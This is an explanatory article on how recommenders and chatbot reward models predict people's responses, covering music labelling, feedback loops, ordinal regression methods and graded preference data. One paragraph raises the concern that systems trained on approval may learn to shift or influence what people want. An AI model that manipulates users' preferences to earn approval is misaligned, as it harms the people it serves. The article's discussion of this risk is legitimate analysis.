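# Predicting how people respond to content, and the risks of steering them toward what they are predicted to like

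## How a service predicts what people will like

A recommender is a system that chooses or orders content for a person by predicting that person's response. Streaming services, online shops, news sites and social networks rely on recommenders because their catalogues hold far more than anyone could look through. Engineers train the models behind these systems on human judgements and behaviour, such as experts' labels for songs, viewers' ratings of films, and records of what people clicked, played or skipped. Chatbot developers use a similar model, called a reward model, to predict how much people will approve of an answer, and then use those predictions to train the chatbot. A company that can predict what a person will like can also choose, and increasingly generate, content that scores well on the prediction. People disagree about whether this is good for the person, and much of the disagreement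 depends on what exactly the models predict.

Music is a convenient way to show the parts of a prediction system, because several services have published accounts of how theirs work. In this example, a streaming service has just added a slow recording by a little-known piano trio, and a listener, Mara, has never heard of the band.

### Labelling the catalogue

The American radio service Pandora employs trained musicologists to describe songs for its Music Genome Project. According to *MGP2*, a post by CamiloPandora on the company's forum, analysts in the early years scored each song on a fixed set of "genes" with a ten-point scale. Such scores are ordinal labels, which means that they rank songs but the step from 2 to 3 need not equal the step from 8 to 9, and this affects the choice of model. Analysts now pick tags from taxonomies of mood, genre, instrumentation, vocals and lyrics, and the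 genre taxonomy alone has more than 1,400 subgenres.

*Extending Music Annotation Schemas* (Plachouras, Benetos and Pauwels, 2026) puts listening of this quality at several minutes per track. Pandora's analysts have covered about 2.2 million songs in a quarter of a century, and the catalogue holds tens of millions more, so an analyst will probably never hear the trio's recording.

CamiloPandora's *The Future of the Music Genome Project®* describes how a model labels songs that no analyst has heard. Software first converts the audio of every song into an embedding, a list of numbers that a computer can compare with other such lists. Engineers then use the songs that already have labels to train a model to predict the label from the embedding. To tell live recordings from studio ones, for instance, they used tens of thousands of known examples of each. Finally, they run the model on the unlabeled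 songs, and it tags the trio's recording as calm, instrumental jazz.

This can take surprisingly few labelled songs. Plachouras and his co-authors used *MGPHot* (Oramas, Gouyon and colleagues, 2025), a public offshoot of Pandora's work with expert ratings on 58 attributes for more than 21,000 American chart songs from 1958 to 2022. They held back seven attributes at a time, such as how breathy or nasal the singing is, and gave each method only 8, 32 or 128 labelled tracks to learn them from. With 128 tracks, simple linear models on top of existing audio embeddings came close to a network trained on the labels of the full training set. Some human listening is still worth paying for, because two audio-language models that received a written description of each attribute, but no labelled tracks, had larger errors than a baseline that gave every song the same average rating.

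### Judging a song and liking it

"Calm" and "jazz" are judgements about the recording, and predicting them is a different kind of task from predicting whether Mara will enjoy it. McAuley's textbook *Personalized Machine Learning* distinguishes the two by what counts as a correct answer. Conventional machine learning treats the label as a truth to match as closely as possible, whereas in personalised learning the right answer depends on the person. Experts may disagree about whether a track is jazz, but their disagreement is about the track. Mara can agree that it is calm jazz and dislike it for that reason.

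Spotify divides the work between editors and software for some of its playlists. For Songs to Sing in the Car, editors gather a large pool of songs they consider "singable", a quality they find hard to specify to an algorithm, according to Spotify's *Humans + Machines*. Software then selects songs from the pool and orders them for each listener.

A wrong prediction that someone will dislike something is also harder to detect than a wrong description of the content. If a model tags a thrash metal song as calm, anyone who hears it can report the error. But if a model wrongly predicts that Mara would dislike the trio, the service does not play it to her, so it collects no reaction that could show the prediction was wrong.

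### From prediction to play

To predict Mara's response, a service needs a second model that takes in her history. A large catalogue usually requires several models in sequence, since scoring every track for every request would take too much computation. *Gryphon* (2026), a study of one music service, reports typical proportions for such a sequence. More than 15 separate generators proposed 10,000 candidate tracks per request, a rough filter cut these to 3,000, and a slower, more thorough model ranked what remained. Engineers at the Russian service Yandex Music have since tested a single model in place of such a sequence. They tried it on smart speakers, in a stream that starts without the listener naming an artist, genre or mood (Sona Team, 2026, *Sona Technical Report*).

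The model takes up to 8,192 of the listener's past events. Each event records the track and artist, how much of the track played, and whether the listener pressed "like". The model uses this history to generate candidates and scores each one separately for every kind of response it predicts. It has no separate control for "calm". Another model turns the first 90 seconds of audio, along with the title, artist and tags, into numbers. Further training gives tracks with similar audiences more similar numbers, so the numbers reflect both what a song is like and who tends to play it.

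The main score comes from a larger "teacher" model, trained on responses ranked from best to worst as like, play, skip and dislike. When a listener responded differently to two tracks offered close together in time, training pushes the score of the better-received track above the other's. On pairs kept aside for testing, the teacher ranked the better-received track first about 62% of the time, with bigger differences in response counting for more; guessing would give 50%. The pairs were hard to rank because an earlier recommender had already picked both tracks for that listener. Even so, a prediction about any one song is unreliable, and a service benefits from such predictions by making a very large number of them.

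A ranking rule then turns the scores into a choice. At Yandex, the rule is a fixed weighted sum of the scores, with weights set by people. In one live experiment, the team varied the weight on predicted likes without changing the underlying models. With no extra weight on likes, listening time rose 2.05% compared with the existing system, and the number of likes did not clearly change. With the heaviest weight they tried, listening time rose by a similar 2.28%, but likes rose 11.93%. What a service plays therefore depends on its ranking rule as well as the accuracy of its predictions.

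The rule can also include factors unrelated to the listener. Under Spotify's Discovery Mode programme, artists and labels mark songs as priorities, and Spotify makes those songs more likely to appear in personalised sessions in return for a commission on the resulting streams. Spotify says it recommends only songs that listeners will very probably enjoy.

### What a response is worth

Suppose the rule selects the trio and the speaker plays it. Mara can give explicit feedback, which is an opinion she states, such as a rating, a review or a press of "like". She can also respond through engagement, which is behaviour from which the service infers an opinion, such as a click, a full play or a skip after ten seconds. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, point out that engagement is plentiful but gives only indirect evidence,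 and that a lack of response does not mean dislike. Mara, for example, has never come across most of the songs she hasn't played.

Music makes the ambiguity worse, because people often put it on while doing something else. A complete play may mean that Mara loved the trio or that she was in the shower. Clicks and views may also be systematically biased. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that they disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, so models trained on them learn what people react to more than what they would choose on reflection. According to the studies reviewed in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), asking people directly gets closer to their own view of what satisfied them. But behaviour is far easier to collect in bulk, so services train mostly on engagement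 and add explicit feedback where they can get it.

Whatever Mara does next becomes training data. At Yandex, the median delay between a listening event and a live model that has learned from it is 45 minutes. This creates a feedback loop, which *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) defines as a cycle in which people's choices train the recommender and its recommendations influence their later choices. In a seven-day test, the new Yandex model raised total listening time by 6.30% and the number of active users by 4.53%. It also drew on a smaller part of the catalogue than the system it replaced, which the team plans to investigate. Because the model changes so much of the existing system, the team wants to test it for several months before full release.

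### Three things that can narrow

When people say that a recommender "narrows" someone, they may mean that it narrows the model's estimate of the person, what the person consumes, or the person's preference, meaning the disposition to like some content over other content. Barlacchi et al. keep these separate in their simulations. One function holds the recommender's scores, another holds the simulated user's leanings, and a log records what the user picks. Outside a simulation, a service has the scores and a record of what the person picks on that service, but it cannot observe the person's preference.

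Each of the three can narrow alone. Say that Mara enjoys jazz, folk and techno equally and divides her listening evenly among them.

- **The estimate narrows.** Mara starts playing her folk and techno on the radio and uses the streaming service only at dinner, for jazz. The service's data now show a jazz listener. Her listening as a whole is as varied as before, and so is her taste.
- **Consumption narrows.** The model puts her chance of enjoying the next track at 81% for jazz, 80% for folk and 79% for techno, which is a broad and accurate picture. The ranking rule always plays the top scorer, so she hears nothing but jazz. She would still enjoy the other two if they came on.
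- **Preference narrows.** Mara tires of folk and techno, but her flatmates keep choosing them on the shared speaker and she leaves them on. She hears the same mixture as before and the model goes on predicting that she likes all three.

The second case matters most when interpreting the evidence, because a change in listening is easy to mistake for a change in taste. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports a field experiment in which some Spotify users received personalised podcast recommendations for a limited period. The experiment found no lasting effect on what those users streamed after the recommendations stopped, including the podcasts they sought out themselves.

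### One listener and all listeners

Variety can also be measured either for each person (individual diversity) or across all users (collective diversity), and one can rise while the other falls. Suppose Mara plays jazz and folk while Tom plays metal and techno, so each plays two genres and together they play four. A recommender then leads both of them to play jazz, metal and pop instead. Individual diversity has risen because each now plays three genres, but collective diversity has fallen because together they also play only three. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) found that individual diversity rose and collective diversity fell among simulated shoppers under all but one of the recommenders it compared.

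How diversity is measured also matters. Barlacchi and his co-authors use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every item gets the same number of plays and approaches 1 when a few items get nearly all of them. For an individual, they include only the items that person has played. Someone who plays two songs five times each therefore scores 0, as does someone who plays ten songs once each. Their measure of individual diversity thus captures how evenly people spread their listening but can miss how many different songs they play.

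### How far ahead the system looks

A system's horizon is how far ahead it counts the results of its present choice. With a short horizon, it plays whatever is most likely to get a click or a full play now, while with a long one it counts what follows over weeks or months, such as whether the listener keeps coming back. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes how Spotify combines the two for podcasts, with a "clickiness" score for the chance of brief engagement and a "stickiness" score for the number of days, out of the next 60, on which the person will return to the show. The short-term signal can be a poor guide to the long-term one. In the paper's simulations on Spotify data, an algorithm that judged shows by whether people came back the next day did badly at finding those with strong engagement over 60 days. In Spotify's *MAKE IT PERSONAL*, an executive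 at the company says that looping a person's 20 favourite songs would keep them in the app a few minutes longer today but would eventually bore them.

There are three main views of what happens when services optimise content toward predicted preferences. The first is that it serves people by finding them things they enjoy and would otherwise have missed. The second is that it narrows their taste, because the feedback loop shows them more and more of the same. The third, and most worrying, is that it rewards systems for changing what people want, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. People who hold these views disagree about whether recommendation narrows what people choose, whether it changes what they want, whether systems trained on approval learn to influence the people who give it, and which of a person's preferences a system should serve.

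## How ordinal regression turns graded labels into predictions

Many of the predictions in this dispute are based on ordinal labels, such as one to five stars for a film, a calmness grade for a song, or "slightly better" for one chatbot answer over another. Ordinal regression is a family of models that predict such labels using only their order, without treating them as ordinary numbers that can be averaged.

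### Why stars are not quantities

Averaging stars assumes that the step from one star to two is as large as the step from four to five. Psychologists make the same assumption when they average answers on a Likert scale, which runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, surveyed articles mentioning "Likert" in three psychology journals and found that every one that analysed ordinal data treated the labels as numbers. They showed that this can produce an effect where none exists, hide a real one, or reverse the order of two groups. Averaging several ordinal questions does not solve the problem, and researchers cannot reliably detect it while treating the labels as numbers. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) wrote a tutorial on fitting ordinal models instead.

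In one of the article's reversals, a comparison of average stars and an ordinal model gave strongly opposite answers about which of two films people rated higher. Kruschke's blog post *Don't treat ordinal data as metric* (2018) describes a similar analysis of 30 films. Kruschke fitted a numerical model, which treated each star as one unit, and an ordinal model, which did not. The models otherwise had the same structure, but they ranked the films quite differently. The ordinal model put film 10 well above film 26, while the numerical model reversed their order. The ordinal model also matched the actual distribution of star ratings much more closely.

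An ordinal model treats each rating as a coarse measure of an opinion on a continuous scale. In Kruschke's version, both the average and the spread of opinions can differ between films, and a difference in spread can give the film with the higher average opinion a lower average rating. In an invented example, viewers give five stars if their opinion is above 4.5, four stars if it is between 3.5 and 4.5, and so on down to one star below 1.5. Opinions of a divisive film average 4.8, with a standard deviation of 3, and opinions of a safe film average 4.2, with a standard deviation of 0.8. If both sets of opinions follow a bell curve, 54% of viewers give the divisive film five stars and 14% give it one. The safe film gets five stars from 35%, four from 46% and one from almost nobody. The divisive film therefore averages 3.85 stars and the safe film 4.15. Every opinion above 4.5 counts as five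 stars, so strong enthusiasm for the divisive film cannot fully offset its low ratings.

If opinions of the two films were equally spread out, the film with the higher average opinion would also have the higher average rating. The reversal also depends on the assumption that opinions follow a bell curve. The ratings don't show how far above 4.5 the admirers' opinions go, so the model estimates this from the shape of the other ratings. A close fit to the data supports that estimate but does not prove it. Someone choosing a film for a group might still reasonably pick the safe one.

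### From one score to five probabilities

The usual form of ordinal regression is the cumulative link model, which the statistician Peter McCullagh set out in 1980. The model uses an item's features to compute one number, the latent score. Thresholds then divide the range of possible scores into labels, so five labels need four thresholds. If *s* is the latent score and θₖ is the threshold between label *k* and the next label up, then

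P(label ≤ k) = σ(θₖ − s), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The function σ, called the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. It equals 0.5 at zero, so an item whose score falls exactly on a threshold has an even chance of a label on either side. Statisticians call this version the ordered logit model. Kruschke used the ordered probit model, which replaces σ with the corresponding function for a bell curve. In both, the probability of one particular label is the difference between two neighbouring cumulative probabilities:

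P(label = k) = σ(θₖ − s) − σ(θₖ₋₁ − s).

Suppose a service asks listeners how calm the piano trio's recording is, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). The model's thresholds are −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and the recording's latent score is 1. The probability of a 1 is σ(−2 − 1), or 0.047. The probability of a 2 or lower is σ(−0.5 − 1), or 0.182, so the probability of exactly 2 is 0.182 − 0.047 = 0.135. The same method gives probabilities of about 0.05, 0.14, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.27 for labels 1 to 5. The median label, where the cumulative probability first reaches one half, is 4.

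Tom is a stricter judge of calm and reserves the top grades for near-silent music. We represent him by raising every threshold by 1, to −1, 0.5, 1.5 and 3. The recording hasn't changed, so its score is still 1. The probabilities become 0.12, 0.26, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.12, and the median label falls to 3.

The best single label to predict for Tom depends on what kind of mistake matters. His median label is 3, and predicting the median gives the smallest average error, measured in levels. But 3 is slightly less likely than either 2 or 4 because its interval is narrower, so a service that counts only exact matches should predict 2 or 4.

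Raising all of Tom's thresholds by 1 has the same effect on his labels as lowering every song's score by 1. We therefore cannot tell from his ratings whether he grades strictly or hears every song as less calm than other people do. The same problem arises when he rates how much he likes songs, because grading strictly and enjoying music less can produce identical ratings.

### Training the model

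Training sets the weights that turn features into a score, as well as the thresholds. The computer starts from rough values and goes through the labelled songs many times. For each song, it computes the score, measures how badly the score fits the listener's label (the loss), and adjusts the weights and thresholds slightly to reduce it.

The likelihood loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the observed label. If a listener labels the trio's recording 4, the loss is −log 0.35, or about 1.04. Training then pushes the score up slightly, toward 1.25, the middle of the interval for a 4. If the listener labels it 1, the loss is 3.05, and training pushes the score down almost nine times as hard.

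The all-threshold loss compares the score with every threshold. For a label of 4, the score should be above the three lower thresholds and below the top one. Each threshold adds a penalty, which is small when the score is well on the correct side and grows steadily on the wrong side. For the trio's score of 1, the two losses are:

| Listener's label | Model's probability | Likelihood loss | All-threshold loss |
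|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 6.04 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 2.00 | 3.04 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 2.04 |

The all-threshold loss rises faster for distant labels, because a label of 1 puts the score on the wrong side of three thresholds. *Loss Functions for Preference Levels* (Rennie and Srebro, 2005) compared losses on film ratings from the MovieLens website. The all-threshold loss gave the smallest average error, beating both a loss that used only the thresholds on either side of the correct label and a classifier that ignored the order of the labels. Its advantage in predicting exactly the right label was too small to be sure of.

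Rennie and Srebro also tried least squares, which treats the stars as numbers. Its predictions were off by 1.33 stars on average, while the other methods' average errors were all below 0.8. Treating stars as numbers probably hurts accuracy less than this gap suggests, since a more elaborate number-based model in a 2009 study by Microsoft researchers was off by only about 0.7 on MovieLens ratings.

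Neural networks often learn the same task as a series of yes/no questions. For labels from 1 to 5, the questions are whether the label is above 1, above 2, above 3 and above 4, so a label of 4 becomes yes, yes, yes, no. The network has one output for each question, and the predicted label is 1 plus the number of questions where the probability of "yes" exceeds 0.5. In *Ordinality in Discrete-level Question Difficulty Estimation*, Thuy, Loginova and Benoit (2025) explain that if each output has its own weights, the probabilities can contradict each other, a problem called rank inconsistency. For example, the network might give "above 2" a probability of 0.45 and "above 3" a probability of 0.55. The probability of a 3 would then be 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10, which is impossible.

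CORAL, a method from 2020, removes the inconsistency by using the same weights for every question. Only a constant differs between them:

P(label > k) = σ(s + bₖ).

Minimising CORAL's loss provably puts the constants in order, from largest to smallest, so the predicted probability of "above 3" never exceeds that of "above 2". Replacing bₖ with −θₖ gives the cumulative model again. CORAL's loss, summed over the yes/no questions, is also the same as the all-threshold loss.

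A later method called CORN keeps separate weights for each level but learns conditional probabilities. For example, it learns whether a label is above 3 only from songs whose label is above 2. Multiplying the probabilities up to a given level gives the chance that a label is above that level. Because no probability is greater than 1, this chance cannot rise from one level to the next.

The yes/no questions can also preserve disagreement between raters. Suppose two listeners grade the trio 4 and a third grades it 2. Standard training would keep only the majority grade. In *Classifying Phonotrauma Severity from Vocal Fold Images with Soft Ordinal Regression*, Matton, Balaji and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model on the share of raters who graded above each level. For the trio, those shares would be 1, ⅔, ⅔ and 0. The researchers used vocal fold images from 214 people, graded by how much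 damage was visible. Three surgeons had independently graded 151 of the images, and all three agreed on only 49% of them. The model's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 10 percentage points on average, compared with 16 for CORN. Its predictions were slightly less accurate than CORN's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### When one score is not enough

The cumulative model assumes that a feature has the same effect at every threshold, which statisticians call the proportional-odds assumption. In the model, the odds of a label above *k* are e raised to the power (s − θₖ). A feature that adds 0.7 to the score therefore doubles the odds of a label above 1 and the odds of a label above 4.

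The assumption fails when different features matter at different points on the scale. Distorted guitars may determine whether a song is calm, but they cannot help separate a 4 from a 5 if no song in that range has any. The assumption also fails when a feature divides opinion. Compared with the safe film, the invented divisive film had lower odds of getting more than one star but higher odds of getting more than four. Shifting a single score cannot produce both differences. One way to check the assumption is to fit a separate model to each yes/no question and see whether the features have similar weights each time.

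A neural network relaxes the assumption somewhat because it can combine features in complicated ways before producing a score, but it still has to reduce each item to one number.

It is unclear how much this matters in practice. On the vocal fold images, CORAL did worse than the methods with separate weights, and Matton and colleagues suspect that its shared weights were too restrictive. The signs that distinguish healthy folds from mildly damaged ones may differ from those that distinguish moderate damage from severe.

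Thuy and colleagues give the same explanation for a more severe failure. They trained networks to predict which school grade, from 3 to 9, a science question was written for, and CORAL predicted only grade 3 or grade 9. But the best method in the comparison, judged on the whole predicted distribution, was the team's own ordered logit network. It also computes one score per question and cuts it at thresholds, so shared weights alone cannot explain why CORAL failed. Differences in training seem a more likely cause. The ordered logit network's thresholds started at values that made all the grades equally likely, and their learning rate was 100 times that of most of the network.

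When labels have only a few levels, the choice of method may make little difference. On a reading task with three levels of difficulty, a classifier that ignored the order of the levels was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 86.1% for the ordered logit network.

### A scale for each person

A recommender serves many people like Tom, each with a different idea of what four stars means. *Collaborative Filtering on Ordinal User Feedback* (Koren and Sill, 2013) describes OrdRec, a recommender that allows for these differences. It does so by learning separate thresholds for each user, as Knyazev and Oosterhuis (2023) explain in *A Lightweight Method for Modeling Confidence in Recommendations with Learned Beta Distributions*. OrdRec works on top of most existing models that predict a person's ratings from other people's, and it outputs a probability for each possible rating as well as a single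 best guess.

The underlying model is often matrix factorisation, which learns a short list of numbers for each user and each item. It multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results to get a latent score. If Mara's list is (0.9, −0.2) and the trio's is (1.0, −0.5), the score is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. Real lists are longer, and most versions also add one constant for the user and another for the item, since some people rate everything highly and some items please nearly everyone. OrdRec then applies Mara's own thresholds to the score. If these were −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, the five probabilities would be the same as in the calmness example. Here they would describe how much she likes the recording, with a 35% chance of four stars and a 27% chance of five.

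Microsoft researchers had already used personal thresholds in a system called Matchbox. The system, described in Stern, Herbrich and Graepel's *Matchbox* (2009), can also use facts such as a viewer's age or a film's genre, which helps with people who have rated very little. In a test on about a million MovieLens ratings, personal thresholds made the predictions much more accurate. With them, even a version without taste lists beat the best earlier result the researchers cited. They attributed this to people's rating habits. Of four users picked at random, one never gave five stars, while two gave five stars more often than any other rating.

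A model can therefore become much better at predicting ratings without learning anything new about what people like. Changing Mara's thresholds changes the ratings the model predicts for her, but it leaves her films in the same order, because a film with a higher score still has a higher expected rating. Knyazev and Oosterhuis ran experiments on ten million MovieLens ratings, given in half-star steps. People choose whole stars much more often than half stars, probably because of the rating interface. When the researchers' model learned how wide to make the interval for each rating, the share of ratings it predicted exactly rose from 31% to 44%, but the quality of its rankings hardly changed.

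Personal thresholds can still help a ranking indirectly, because they stop strict and generous raters from distorting the model's estimates of the items. If Mara gives one film four stars and Tom gives another three, the stars alone do not show which film is better. In *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025) study how much worse a ranking system performs when it does not know its users' thresholds.

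A person's scale can also change over time. Someone who has just given several high ratings is more likely to give another, an effect called anchoring. Matchbox allows for this by slightly increasing its uncertainty about each user's thresholds as time passes, so that recent ratings count for more. It does the same for people's tastes and items' popularity. If Mara starts giving lower ratings, her taste may have changed or she may have become a stricter grader. The model divides the change between these two explanations partly according to built-in assumptions about how fast tastes and thresholds drift. Ratings alone are therefore weak evidence that a person's preferences have shifted.

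### Two albums with the same average

A single predicted rating leaves out how much the rating could vary. Suppose a model expects Mara to give an average of 3.75 stars to each of two albums, with these probabilities:

| Album | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 0% | 5% | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Risky | 20% | 5% | 5% | 20% | 50% |

The pleasant album is the better choice for background music at dinner, because there is only a 5% chance she would give it one or two stars. The risky album is better if the service wants to notify her about one album she might love. The two albums would tie if the service ranked them by expected stars.

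Knyazev and Oosterhuis ran a test that resembles the notification case. Each system could recommend one film to each of a limited number of users, and a recommendation counted as a success only if the user had rated the film 4.5 stars or higher. The researchers' own model, which estimates the confidence of each prediction, did better than the alternatives.

The standard version of OrdRec could not distinguish the two albums. It has separate thresholds for each user but assumes the same amount of random variation for every item. If two albums have the same expected rating for Mara, they must therefore have the same latent score and the same five probabilities. It can represent two listeners with the same expected rating but different spreads, because their thresholds can differ. Knyazev and Oosterhuis's model learns both an average and a level of confidence for each user-item pair. It computes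 both from the same lists of numbers, so it is not much more complex than ordinary matrix factorisation. Its confidence also predicted the size of its errors better than OrdRec's did.

A wide spread can mean Mara's reaction is hard to predict, or just that the model has little data about the album. In the second case, playing her the album would give the model useful data. A cautious service can rank items by the low end of their likely ratings, while a service trying out unfamiliar music can rank them by the high end.

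### Grading pairs of chatbot answers

Chatbot developers often ask raters to compare two answers to the same prompt. The rater says which answer is better and by how much, from "negligibly better" to "significantly better". Reward models learn from these comparisons to score individual answers, and most of them use the Bradley–Terry model, in which

P(rater prefers answer A) = σ(score of A − score of B).

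This uses only the winner, so a narrow win counts as much as a very clear one.

Some developers have tried to use fixed numbers to restore information about how strong each preference was. For Llama 2, Meta's researchers experimented with requiring the better answer to outscore the other by a margin of 3 points if it was labelled "significantly better", and 2, 1 or 0 points for the weaker grades. Another team multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1, depending on the grade. A third assigned each grade a fixed probability, from 0.95 down to 0.65, that the preferred answer was really better.

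*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) objects that none of these methods models how people choose a grade. A developer has to pick the numbers by hand, and again whenever the grades change. Using margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 also treats the grades as equally far apart, which is the same mistake as averaging star ratings.

Their alternative applies the cumulative model to the difference between the two answers' scores. With seven grades, from −3 (A is significantly worse) to +3 (A is significantly better), the model needs six thresholds, which it learns together with the scores. If the thresholds are −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and answer A scores 1 point higher than B, the most likely grade is "A is slightly better", with a probability of 24%, but there is still an 18% chance that the rater prefers B. The version that worked best in their experiments requires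 the thresholds to be symmetrical around zero, as these are, so that swapping the two answers reverses the grade.

When a model learns the thresholds and scores together, both could grow forever. If every training example already falls in the right interval, doubling all the scores and thresholds lowers the loss, and doubling them again lowers it further. To prevent this, the researchers add a penalty for large thresholds.

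In one experiment, the model predicted the exact strength of preference about 55% of the time on validation data and came within one level about 85% of the time. These figures may be a little optimistic because the team also used the validation data to choose which version of a model to keep. On 448 test examples from a different dataset, the model was exactly right 29.7% of the time and within one level 72.5% of the time. Being within one level is an easy target on a seven-level scale, but the older methods, which train models with fixed margins, weights or probabilities, did much worse. With thresholds fitted after training, the best of these models came within one level only 48.7% of the time.

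The benefit is less consistent when the task is to pick the better answer. Afsharrad and colleagues compared the methods on two benchmarks, using two training datasets and three language models. The symmetrical ordinal method had the best average score in seven of the twelve comparisons. In one of those seven, it made 282 errors on the RewardBench benchmark, compared with 433 for a plain Bradley–Terry model.

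They also report that when a model preferred the wrong answer, that answer's average lead fell from 3.83 points to 0.50. This drop is harder to interpret because two reward models may score answers on different scales. The penalty on large thresholds also keeps the ordinal model's scores small, which would shrink its errors even if it were no better at judging answers.

The exact grades seem to matter little for picking the preferred response. When the researchers moved every training label up or down one level at random, the model averaged 84.6% on RewardBench, compared with 84.3% with the original labels. Replacing half the labels with completely random ones reduced the average to 75.7%.

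Unlike OrdRec, this reward model has one set of thresholds for all raters. If an enthusiastic rater chooses "significantly better" where a reserved one chooses "slightly better", the model learns a larger difference from the first rater, even if both prefer the answer equally strongly.

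## How well models predict mood, genre and other judgements

Ordinal regression suits questions such as "how calm is this song, from 1 to 5", but most systems that predict mood and similar judgements don't use this method. Researchers usually train a model to predict the average of people's answers, or to sort items into unordered categories. The accuracy of these systems depends on the model, what the researchers asked people, and how much people agreed.

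### Turning a judgement into a target

Researchers usually describe mood with two scales, valence (how pleasant it is) and arousal (how energetic it is). An angry metal song, for example, has low valence and high arousal. Some models predict a position on each scale. Others predict only one of four quadrants, such as "pleasant and calm" for a lullaby.

Genres are categories with no natural order, so a genre model usually picks one label from a list. But listeners can also rate how strongly a song belongs to each genre. These ratings are ordinal labels, and they allow a song to be very much jazz and slightly folk. The same kind of rating works for descriptions such as "violent" or "quotable".

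### The MovieLens tag genome

The tag genome applies this idea to films. GroupLens' *MovieLens Tag Genome Dataset 2021* (2021) contains 10.5 million scores for how strongly each of 1,084 tags applies to each of 9,734 films. A service can use scores like these to let a viewer ask for a film like the last one but with less comedy.

A model computed all of these scores using human answers from an earlier survey. Researchers had asked people how strongly a tag applied to films they had seen, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "very strongly". Excluding "not sure" responses, there were 51,163 answers, or about one for every 200 scores in the released dataset.

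Kotkov, Maslov and Neovius (2021), in *Revisiting the Tag Relevance Prediction Problem*, compared ways of predicting the survey answers. The original method was a regression with eight features for each film-tag pair:

- whether any user had attached the tag to the film
- how often the tag appeared in the film's reviews, counted in two ways
- how closely the tag matched the film's other tags, and how closely it matched the reviews
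- the film's average star rating
- how similar the film's ratings were to those of films with the tag
- an estimate from another model that combined the other features.

The researchers gave the same features to a small neural network, along with the identity of the tag. Always guessing the average answer gave a mean error of 1.451 points, compared with 0.833 for the original regression and 0.811 for the network. Most of the improvement over guessing therefore came from the features, as the network's error was only 2.6% lower than the regression's. Neither model is truly ordinal, since both output a single number and the network learned from averages whenever several people had answered about the same pair.

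Part of the 0.8-point error on the five-point scale comes from disagreement between people. If one viewer says a film is "very strongly" violent and another chooses the level below, no single prediction can match both. Kotkov and colleagues calculated that the lowest possible error was 0.19 for the whole dataset and 0.041 for their test sets, and concluded that there was plenty of room to improve.

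These minimums are too low because only 5,942 of the 40,013 film-tag pairs had more than one answer. For every other pair, the calculation assumes a perfect model would match the single answer exactly, even though a second person might have disagreed. The test sets contained even fewer repeated pairs, so their minimum was lower still.

The published numbers allow a rough correction. About 17,000 answers, a third of the total, belong to pairs with several answers. The whole minimum of 0.19 must come from these answers, so the minimum for them alone is about 0.57. Even that is probably too low, because the best prediction for two or three answers partly fits their random errors. Pairs with several answers may not be typical, but the models are probably much closer to the limit than the paper suggests.

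People also disagreed more about subjective tags, such as "bad acting", than about objective ones, such as "courtroom". Two judges had sorted the tags into these groups. Among film-tag pairs with several answers, the average standard deviation was 0.87 for subjective tags and 0.71 for objective ones. (Kotkov and colleagues state the reverse in their conclusion, but their abstract and results both report more disagreement about subjective tags.) The gap is fairly small, perhaps because people forget whether a film had a courtroom scene, or differ on how much of a film must take place in a courtroom for the tag to apply "very strongly".

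### Predicting the mood of a song

*A Regression Approach to Music Emotion Recognition* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2008) was an early attempt to predict both mood scales from sound. The researchers took 25-second clips from 195 Western, Chinese and Japanese pop songs and asked 253 volunteers to rate ten clips each, using 11 levels for each scale. They then trained a model to predict each song's average ratings from audio features such as pitch, rhythm and dissonance.

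Studies of this kind usually report R², the share of the variation in the labels that a model explains. A perfect model scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0. Yang and colleagues reached 0.58 for arousal and 0.28 for valence.

*Memo2496* (Li, Chen and Zhang, 2025) had 30 musically trained annotators move a point around the valence-arousal plane while listening to instrumental tracks. *Aligning MusicLLM with Emotion using Instruction Tuning and Feedback-Driven Alignment* (Hasumi and Naptali, 2026) used two existing collections, DEAM and MERGE, to test a simple model that takes audio embeddings as input and a language model that takes in music and writes its rating as text.

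| Model | Music | Arousal R² | Valence R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2008 | 195 pop songs | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Li and colleagues | 2,496 instrumental tracks | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Hasumi and Naptali, simple model | DEAM | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Hasumi and Naptali, simple model | MERGE | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Hasumi and Naptali, language model | DEAM | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Hasumi and Naptali, language model | MERGE | 0.55 | 0.29 |

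All of these systems treat the labels as plain numbers. Their R² scores are not directly comparable, so the small improvement in the table's arousal scores over 17 years may not mean that the models barely improved. An error of the same size lowers R² less when the labels are more spread out. The 2008 team chose songs with a clear dominant mood and spread them evenly across the four quadrants, which made a high score easier to reach.

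The labels also mean different things. MERGE's labels come mostly from tags on the AllMusic website, which its creators converted to numbers using a dictionary of how pleasant and energetic people find words. A model that does well on MERGE predicts how AllMusic describes a song, which may differ from how listeners would rate it.

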